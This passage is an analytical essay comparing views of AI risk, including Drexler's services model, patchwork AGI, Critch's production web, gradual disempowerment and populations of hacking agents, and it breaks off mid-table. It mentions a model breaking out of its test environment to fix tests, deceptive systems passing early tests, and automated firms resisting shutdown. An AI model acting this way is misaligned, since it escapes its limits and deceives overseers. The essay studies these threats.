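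Self-improvement would also look different. Omohundro's chess robot rewrites its own code and must avoid damaging its goal in the process. In Drexler's version, one program proposes a new network design, another generates training data and another evaluates the result, and developers discard each program when a better one arrives. Drexler asks of such improvement, "where is the self?" in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), a restatement of his views. Progress could speed up enormously without any system modifying itself.

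Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a goal that has a short deadline and a small budget. An agent with that goal gains nothing by seizing a power station. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the 2019 report on his blog, Bayesian Investor, took this to be a claim about normal software engineering. In his reading, each component has a goal limited to a specific output, and a system built from such components doesn't need a much broader goal.

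A diffuse system could still acquire a long-term goal, just as a company can pursue profit for decades even though its departments have narrow tasks. Drexler called for further study of how to avoid emergent agent-like behaviour. He also expected something like instrumental goals to appear as "tropisms", tendencies like a plant's growth towards light. For example, if successful services earn money and their owners spend it on more chips, the whole system keeps gaining resources, although no part of it is trying to make the system grow.

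He also did not think a world of AI services would be safe. He listed dangers including better tools for criminals, addictive applications, and services that make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expected superintelligent services to exist before anyone built such an agent, and thought they could help contain it.

### What training selects for

Drexler thinks people expect AI to care about its own survival because every intelligent creature they know of does. His selection argument gives a reason to expect training to produce something different.

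Evolution selects whole organisms, which either live long enough to reproduce or leave no descendants. Every animal alive today carries DNA copied through an unbroken line of ancestors going back billions of years, all of which survived long enough to reproduce. Animal intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce.

AI developers select for usefulness at every level. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors on the training tasks. Researchers keep the network designs that learn efficiently, the training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that leads to the behaviour they want. A network that does its tasks slightly better replaces its predecessor, whether or not either had any tendency to protect itself.

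Drexler compares AI to domestic animals. Breeders chose dogs for work and companionship and cattle for docility and productivity, and these traits make the animals less fit for the wild. He expects AI to show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that it applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. Knowledge can also outlast any particular copy of a system if many copies pool what they have learned into one shared update.

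In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's argument to separate two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that stay with it in every context, while a program's goal is a narrow target that depends on the context. Boudry adds that today's systems do nothing unless someone asks them something. This is true of a bare language model, but less true of an agent whose software keeps prompting it to take the next step.

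The selection argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI will have an animal's instinct for survival, but Omohundro's chess robot needs only a goal to resist shutdown. Drexler answers that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about goals without having any of its own. He notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This leaves open whether training for usefulness also produces lasting goals.

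Drexler names several ways AI could become agentic. A system could pick up goal-directed habits from reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn a reward. Language models learn from the writing of people who wanted to live, get rich and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Designers might build in persistent goals. Economic pressure might also favour AI-run companies that look after themselves, a prospect to which Drexler adds "beware!" He calls all of this contingent agency because it comes from particular conditions and choices rather than from intelligence itself.

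That is reassuring only if people choose well. Developers also don't control all of the selection. For instance, a company may find it hard to retire a model that its users have grown attached to, so such a model may last longer even though nobody trained it to survive.

### Drexler's model of an organisation

Drexler thinks people could organise very powerful AI the way they already organise large projects. No single person understands everything about a mission to the Moon. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose between them, other units carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. AI systems could work at every stage, with people making the main choices. Different systems would compete to propose plans and to find flaws in each other's plans. Drexler expects this competition to make it difficult for them to conspire.

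Drexler argues that AI systems with limited tasks would have no reason to seek power, because optimising such a task means using fewer resources, not more. A reader commenting on Owen Cotton-Barratt's guide, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, objected that a salesperson wants to sell as much as possible. Drexler's claim holds for a job like repairing a bridge by June for an agreed price. But businesses also have open-ended aims, such as increasing sales, and they will want AI to help with those too.

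Cotton-Barratt explains that Drexler thinks AI could transform the world without agents, not that agents are impossible. He reads Drexler as describing what people could build, which isn't quite a prediction or a recommendation. The existence of AI agents therefore doesn't refute the services model. But officials can't use the model to predict what AI systems will do next year, because that depends on which of the options companies choose.

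### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may reach general ability before any single agent does, because each agent can hand tasks to another that does them better.

The paper's example is a financial analysis report produced by four AI agents. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, because each lacked a skill or tool that another had.

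The example is less convincing now that one strong model with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs. But *Distributional AGI Safety* also gives an economic reason for dividing the work. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in the economy, with people mainly directing the agents and checking their work.

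How quickly this happens would depend on how easy it is to connect agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which links agents to each other, make connecting them easier. The network will stay sparse if this remains difficult, but it could grow faster than the safety measures for it if connecting agents becomes almost effortless. General ability might build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could find each other and buy the skills they lack.

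The patchwork could include people. If a group of agents set its own objectives and hired a technician to replace a machine part, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, because the technician would do one narrow job and have no say in the objectives.

They find this prospect worrying because most safety methods assume that one institution is developing one powerful system, and can test it before release and correct any problems it finds. If a patchwork arises from agents that different companies have released, nobody can test the whole patchwork. There may also be no clear moment when it becomes generally intelligent. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

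Drexler finds a system of many parts reassuring because he imagines people designing it, with critics, monitors and points where a person decides. The patchwork that worries Tomašev and colleagues has no designer, so it may have none of these safeguards. Having many parts does not by itself make a system safe or dangerous. It matters more whether anyone arranged the parts so that people could see what the whole system was doing and interrupt it.

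A patchwork might also be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues think some groups, such as fully automated firms, could have aims that none of their members has. Others would work more like a financial market, where prices coordinate the participants without any common aim. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with both models.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which they say both hopeful and gloomy forecasts do. Popular diagrams place animals, people and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above people. They reply that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on one scale, and that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge.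 In their view, AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people who are using AI.

They admit that a person can add almost nothing to a computer's play in chess, but they think few important tasks are like chess. Where superhuman speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic controls and people stay in charge of the overall system. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

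Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what an AI is capable of and what it has the power to do. An AI might be capable of running a bank without having permission to move any money. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will gain power, and try to make sure those systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining that much power. They suggest methods that engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access it needs, making actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

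*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a brilliant AI chemist would still need to wait for the results of a drug trial.

Their last reason is that organisations adopt technology slowly and test it as they go. Electric generators took nearly forty years to have much effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. An agent that usually succeeds may still fail too often for a business to rely on it. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a proposal for measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

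They expect this gradual process to catch dangerous systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

Unlike the robot, however, a deceptive system would hide its misbehaviour and pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", and expect AI to improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself. Their case therefore depends on how well the tests detect deception. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may be under particular pressure to deploy systems before they are ready.

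*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems right, because a goal-directed agent could also take decades to spread to every office. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

The example of a phishing attack supports the diffuse-system model more directly. One request asks a model to summarise a person's social media profile, and another asks it to write a persuasive email. Both could come from an honest marketing firm. The harmful plan exists only in the attacker's software, which combines the results, so inspecting the model would not reveal it. The adversary in this attack is the person who arranged the parts, not the model.

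### Tools, agents and the market

Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect people to keep making the important decisions. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people out of that role. Gwern uses "tool AI" to mean a system that only provides information, while a person approves and carries out every action. An agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects agents to be more efficient and valuable than tools, and also more intelligent, because they can learn from acting and learn how to learn.

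Two shops might both use AI to handle complaints. In the first, the AI recommends refunds and a clerk approves each one. In the second, the AI issues the refunds itself, so customers get their money in seconds and the shop doesn't have to pay a clerk. Unless the second shop's AI makes expensive mistakes, the first shop will be under pressure to copy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write that if a person has to approve every decision, either the person starts approving them without scrutiny or the business loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring and audits, which don't slow every action, and they predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. Self-driving cars are their main evidence. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

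Social media is their example of the market failing to do this. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and concern about harm did little to stop them. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, but tracing a social harm to an algorithm is much harder. If that explains the difference, markets will punish unsafe agents only when their failures are easy to see and trace. Failures in a patchwork of agents from many companies would be among the hardest to trace.

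An AI tool might also advise its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. This could happen without the tool wanting independence, as long as its owner wants the best plan and follows it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, that developers can't simply decide to make docile tools. They expect training for effectiveness to make AIs more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. They add that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

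These arguments are strong evidence against a future in which AI only gives advice. They are weaker evidence against the services model, which allows for agents with limited tasks, and no evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, since a patchwork consists of agents. The shop in the example needs an AI that will issue refunds without asking, but that AI doesn't need a goal that lasts after the shop has closed. Market demand explains why companies would build agents, but lasting goals would need another source, such as side effects of training.

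### Barnett's update and its critics

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out a different weakness in the services model. Drexler's 2019 report didn't discuss foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks at a much lower cost. Barnett had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread gradually through the economy.

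He used invented prices to show the difference. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate one task from scratch. Ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate them one at a time as they could afford to. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies automate very little until someone builds the general model, and then automation spreads quickly.

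Barnett also concluded that only a few firms could afford the best foundation models, so a varied collection of AI services would depend on a handful of suppliers. Most of the important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models, and a flaw in one of those models could reappear in products throughout the economy. He thought this danger might be roughly offset because a few large developers are easier to control.

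These conclusions weaken the first premise of the diffuse argument, because parts that look separate to a customer could all fail together. A hospital can replace its AI scheduling service with a competitor's, but the replacement may have the same flaw if both companies adapted the same base model.

Barnett still thought Drexler was right to predict millions of AIs instead of one system that acts as a unit. A critic in the comments thought AI was moving towards the unified system, because copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, and showed no sign of forming factions. The critic added that people who feared a single AI had always expected it to run as many copies, so the number of copies did not show which view was right.

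Barnett answered that copies of GPT-4 did not plan together or pursue long-term aims, and that each did limited tasks for its user, much as Drexler had described. Their values could also vary with their prompts. If a later model took over the world, he expected millions of copies to do it as a coalition. He compared general models to human workers, who can learn almost any job but still specialise.

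The two agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether similar copies would act together given the opportunity. GPT-4 provided little evidence either way because it did so little on its own. Drexler conceded the same year that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them.

### Agents that run for longer

By 2026 agents were doing much more without supervision. In January *The Pulse #159* (Orosz, 2026), a newsletter for software engineers, reported that companies were already experimenting with long-running agents and with software that directs many agents at once. The engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that people use "long-running" in several senses. In one, an agent plans and carries out many steps that depend on each other, and can recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier.

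METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Osmani reports METR's finding that this length has doubled many times since 2019. An agent may finish such a task much faster than the person would.

Longer tasks make the intentional stance more useful. When an agent has been working on a large program all night, assuming that it wants to finish is one of the best ways to predict its next step. Such an agent also has more reason to avoid interruption than a system that translates one sentence. Drexler can reply that even a long task ends, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes agents' work as organised around tasks rather than goals of their own. This reply is weaker for jobs with no natural end, such as keeping a company's network secure.

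Software that directs many agents, by contrast, makes AI more like a diffuse system. It divides a project among instances that may each see only a small part of it, and people can replace any instance while the work continues. The systems of 2026 have therefore moved towards both models. Individual agents are easier to describe as pursuing goals, but they also work in larger groups in which no single agent is essential.

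## How harm could arise with no adversary

A group can move steadily towards an outcome even if no single member is essential. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front picks the route, and different people take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

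Critch calls this an agent-agnostic process, one that tends to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. He thinks some routes to human extinction could work this way. People might correct or shut down one dangerous AI system, or a whole company, and others might soon do the same things.

### The production web

In the story Critch uses as his main example, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing software firms use it to build assistants for managers. An assistant analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon discover that it can also manage their staff directly and even settle disputes between colleagues.

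Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most adopt the software, some even for the chief executive's job. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade heavily with each other. This small economy includes firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms can operate without buying anything from the rest of the economy. Critch calls them the production web.

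One firm in the web then develops an assistant for engineers, which also improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Nobody can win a court case against the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

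Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are endangering human life. By then people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what.

| Version | What starts it | Why people lose oversight |
|---|---|---|
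| 1a | Software replaces managers | Companies stop using banks, so auditors have no records |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Software replaces managers | Banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones |
| 1d | Automated organisations earn a digital currency by arranging deals between companies | It happens within about two years, while people enjoy free houses and read favourable news |

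Competition leads to the same outcome even if some firms delay automating. A firm that keeps its human engineers has higher costs than its rivals, so it either automates later or loses its customers to firms that already have. Someone who understood this pressure could predict the automation without knowing which jobs would go first.

We could explain the disaster by listing the many agents that contributed to it, or by describing the competitive pressure that acted on all of them. Critch thinks both explanations can be true, as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The remedy under the first explanation is to give every AI system a strong preference against harming people, and under the second it is to reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks we probably need both remedies. He also points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a market in which private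 regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

In another of his examples, two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. The machines retaliate automatically in one version, while in the other, officials watch the screens with orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, so putting a person in charge of the final step does not help. More reliable detectors would make the war less likely, but so would an agreement to withdraw the threats.

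The production web story has adversaries by its end, when the companies defend their factories against people who want to close them. In version 1d, armed drones visit heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons. Anyone trying to close such a factory would do well to take the intentional stance towards the company that owns it, and to expect it to resist for instrumentally convergent reasons. The story is better evidence that ordinary competition could create adversaries than that people could lose everything without facing one.

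### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to lose power that depends less on anyone fighting them. It first explains why companies and governments serve people. Some of the reasons are explicit, such as voting and consumer choice, while others are implicit and come from institutions needing people to do the work.

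Strikes show how an implicit safeguard works. A factory owner who ignores the workers' complaints may have to listen when they stop working, because the factory earns nothing without them. A government needs people to collect its taxes, teach in its schools and serve in its army, and it can't function if they all stop cooperating at once. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and if AI could do all these jobs, the safeguard would disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

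Kulveit and colleagues suggest two measures that would help to show how far this had gone: labour's share of income, now about 60 per cent, and consumer spending's share of GDP, now about 70 per cent. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to make things people want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and households spend 70 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times larger. Wages almost disappear, but income from investments and benefits lets households spend 100 units. They are better off, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. Companies now earn nine-tenths of their revenue from other companies and from governments, and have much less reason to care what households want.

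In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks even if their lives are comfortable. This could turn into absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. For instance, data centres might outbid farms for land and power, and households with a tenth of the spending would find it hard to compete.

The same thing could happen in politics and culture. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration and policing would depend less on its citizens' consent. AI systems could produce most of the articles, films and conversation that shape what people believe. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. Companies with more money could buy more political influence, for example, and use it to block taxes that would return some of that money to households. A country that deliberately kept people in their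 jobs might fall behind its rivals, so each country would have reason to wait for the others to go first.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that explicit control, such as voting, would fail once implicit control had gone. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still spend a great deal on them because they can vote. Norway is still a democracy even though its large oil income reduces its need to tax its people. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Neither case shows how well voting would protect people in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

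### Decisive and accumulative risk

A catastrophe could be gradual or sudden whether or not an adversary caused it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they develop. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses after a further event that it would otherwise have survived.

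She finds that these pathways differ in origin, reach and pace. A decisive catastrophe begins with a single superintelligence that can reach nearly every part of society, and the catastrophe accelerates from the start. An accumulative one begins with many AI systems that each do local damage. These smaller disruptions spread only through connected sectors and allow partial recoveries, but the harm gets worse as they add to each other.

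Her main scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is named after the initials of its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes are so common that people no longer share a reliable source of facts, and criminals can use household devices to attack power grids.

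The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that were already unstable crash. People riot as services fail, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left the public distrustful. The disruption also exposes errors in other AI systems, and the failures spread to hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

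This catastrophe has an adversary, since somebody planned the cyberattack. But the attackers need not have wanted a world war, and a healthier society might have repaired the grids and recovered. Catching the attackers after the first blackout would not have stopped the market crash or the riots. The scenario therefore shows how an adversary can do far more damage than it intends, which is a weaker claim than that harm can arise without anyone intending it.

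Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

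### Populations of AI agents

Ecologists can predict that a fish population will collapse without considering what any fish wants. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, a study from the research institute RAND, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose applying this approach to AI. They derive three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate how such models could inform AI policy.

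*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) separately models agents that use hacking to gain resources. The population grows when successful hacks add agents faster than defenders remove them. Growth depends on how capable each agent is and, if the agents collaborate, also on how many there are. With collaboration, there can be a critical size above which the population grows rapidly.

In an invented example, each agent tries to break into one computer a week, and each success adds one agent. Defenders remove a tenth of the agents every week. If the agents work alone and succeed 5 per cent of the time, the population shrinks whatever its size, because every hundred agents gain five and lose ten. Now suppose the agents share what they learn, and their success rate rises in proportion to their number.

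| Agents | Success rate | Added each week | Removed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 15% | 45 | 30 |

The critical size is 200. If defenders removed a fifth of the agents each week instead of a tenth, it would be 400. A developer who tested a hundred of these agents would see them die out, and might wrongly conclude that it was safe to release a thousand. *Ecology of AI Agents* therefore recommends releasing agents in gradually larger numbers and measuring how their abilities change as the population grows.

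Each of these agents aims to break into a computer, but none of them has to want the population to grow, and inspecting a single agent would not reveal whether that would happen. The threshold depends heavily on how much the agents gain from collaborating, which only experiments can show. Success rates can't rise indefinitely, because the agents would run out of easy targets.

### Would loyal AIs warn their owners?

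In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders in the production web do so badly. He argued that if every company had an AI chief executive that sincerely tried to do what its shareholders wanted, each one would automate and trade as quickly as its rivals, then use the profits to benefit the shareholders. If competition was about to make food or oxygen scarce, it would warn the board and look for a way to prevent the shortage. Christiano concluded that Critch had described AI systems that were not aligned with their owners, whatever else was wrong with the market.

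Critch replied that the boards would have asked for this. At first, each AI meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, perhaps even after it warns them of the risks. Every board wishes the others would stop giving their AIs this freedom, but they can't reach an agreement. On this account, the main failure is in bargaining between companies, and each AI follows its instructions.

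Christiano didn't accept that such an AI was aligned. In his view, an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while knowing that its actions will eventually kill them is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning about small errors that compound, but an honest AI that reported its errors would give people many chances to correct them before they compounded that far.

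They also disagreed about how much competition disadvantages companies that care about people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average investor saves 99 per cent of their income, while he saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is only about 31 per cent. Looking after people would then cost too little for competition alone to stop it.

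Critch was more worried about the early years, when a small advantage might let one country dominate another. In his example, a group within one country prioritizes efficient production over human values, and the country gains an advantage. Its rival tolerates a similar group to keep up. He expected the two groups to cooperate with each other better than the countries did, and eventually to overwhelm both countries together. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He objected that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose money, so competition would select against this kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is ordinary trade, and it doesn't explain why the people in both countries would lose.

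Another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. The leading powers have also so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI advisers honestly told these governments that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including their leaders, they would have the motive and the means to stop it. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more. He gave about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single power.

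Loyal advisers might also be wrong. One commenter described honest military AIs that overestimate their own bargaining skill and persuade their governments to make automatic threats, which lead to a war nobody wanted. Shulman doubted that governments would fully hand over such decisions, or that AIs powerful enough to be given them would predict the result so badly. Rohin Shah thought that the production web scenario required both alignment and coordination to fail, and that fixing either would make it implausible.

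Christiano and Shulman make a good case that Critch's version of the production web requires AI systems that fail their owners. Their argument is less effective against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because an AI loyal to its company's shareholders may do nothing for people who own no shares. It could warn the board about every danger to the company and still recommend dismissing the entire workforce. Those workers would have to rely on the government, and on an AI adviser loyal to the officials who use it. The leaders in Shulman's argument would certainly act to save their own lives, but might be less eager to preserve the influence of people they no longer needed.

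### Whether people would let it happen

Somebody makes a choice at every step of the production web. A manager buys the software, a board cancels its meetings with the AI and a minister relaxes a rule. It may seem wrong to say a process caused the harm when we could name the people who approved each part of it.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept and commented as tkgilbert, answered that "agent-agnostic" is a claim about what explains the outcome. If any manager in that position would have bought the software, the structure of the market explains the purchase better than the manager's character does. The useful questions are then whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators. The managers may still deserve blame, but replacing them would change little.

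Critch also quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob uses AI to build a great business at the expense of the world's future. Bob knows roughly what he is choosing and prefers it. The outcome depends on both his selfishness and an AI whose values differ from other people's, so it is hard to say whether it was misuse, an accident or neither. But Bob is not a mastermind, and the same thing could happen through thousands of people like him.

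This reply works only while the pressure on everyone is strong. A reader who admired the post objected that Critch assumes companies will always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes refuse to accept automation. If companies can keep people in charge and still survive, their decisions matter again.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues, where feedback only makes things worse and the public mostly looks on. He finds this hard to believe, because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers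 that AI threatens are highly skilled, and may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government can control both companies and public debate. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, perhaps before the technology arrives.

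He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is therefore likely, but history gives less reason to expect it to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues could add that people would lose the power to strike if nobody needed their work, which suggests that resistance would have its best chance early. Competition between countries might also undo the differences that Jedlička relies on, as in version 1c of the production web, where countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

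### What would count against this view

A story is hard to test if every detail can change without changing the ending. A defender can respond that engineers may be losing their jobs if managers keep theirs, or that damage may still be accumulating if nothing has gone wrong yet. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction, and answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. She wants researchers to watch for critical thresholds and early signs of instability, but she doesn't say where the thresholds are. Unless researchers set them in advance, a decade without serious harm could not count as evidence against her hypothesis.

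Some of the claims are easier to test. If a process is agent-agnostic, removing one participant should make little lasting difference. Suppose regulators closed a company whose AI agents were responsible for a fifth of all online fraud. If other companies' agents soon brought fraud back to its old level, this would support Critch. If fraud stayed a fifth lower, that company mattered more than the market, and regulators could deal with the worst offenders one at a time. If investigators found that correcting one AI system's goals would have prevented a disaster, the discrete-agent model would describe that disaster better.

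Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments and companies will respond less to what people want as they come to need people less. Comparing countries as AI takes over more of their work would test this. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because people might keep their influence through taxes, votes or share ownership. If voters in the most automated countries could still raise taxes on AI companies and have the money spent as they wished, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

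Christiano and Shulman's reply is also testable. Companies could ask their AI systems to report any harm they expect from a whole industry's combined behaviour, including harm that no single company would cause. If the warnings were accurate and rival companies repeatedly gave up profits together because of them, the production web would look much less likely. If the warnings were accurate but each company ignored them for fear of its rivals, that would be the clearest evidence for Critch.

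## When many instances count as one agent

The companies in the production web cause a disaster without agreeing on a plan. A million instances of one AI model might have no plan either, if each serves only its own customer. But they might share a goal, and people would then face one opponent that could act in a million places at once.

A population of AI instances could be a single adversary whose parts all serve one goal. It could also resemble an army, whose soldiers have their own opinions but follow orders, or a crowd, whose members do similar things for their own reasons. The way to stop it depends on which of these it is. Cutting the lines of command can halt an army, but a crowd has none, and any surviving part of a single adversary could carry on with the plan.

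### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of group agency, which List applies to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On this account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A company can meet them too. Its accounts record how things are, its strategy sets out what it is trying to achieve, and its staff act on both.

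List argues that group agents are real, not just a figure of speech. Economists explain prices by treating firms as profit-maximisers, and scholars of international relations often explain the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players. He thinks we have a provisional reason to believe something is an agent if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. This test is stricter than Dennett's, which only requires the intentional stance to predict well.

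Many groups fail the stricter test. The people walking down a street are not an agent, because their separate errands explain everything they do. List also excludes workers on strike. They cooperate and may share an intention, but he thinks the agency remains with the individual workers. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group agent needs an organisational structure for forming judgements together, such as a voting procedure or rules for deliberation. Its members can still disagree, as when ministers fight over policy for years while their government acts as one agent.

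By this standard, a million instances answering separate customers are like the people on the street, because identical weights don't give them a way to form a judgement together. A hundred instances that write to a shared plan, and revise it as results come in, are much more like a firm. The software that connects instances therefore matters at least as much as the weights they share.

### The discursive dilemma

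Majority voting is an obvious way for a group to form judgements, but *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can fail even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose three AI instances must decide whether to install a software update. They agree to install it only if it has passed its tests (P) and they could reverse it later (Q).

| | P: passed its tests | Q: reversible | P and Q |
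|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
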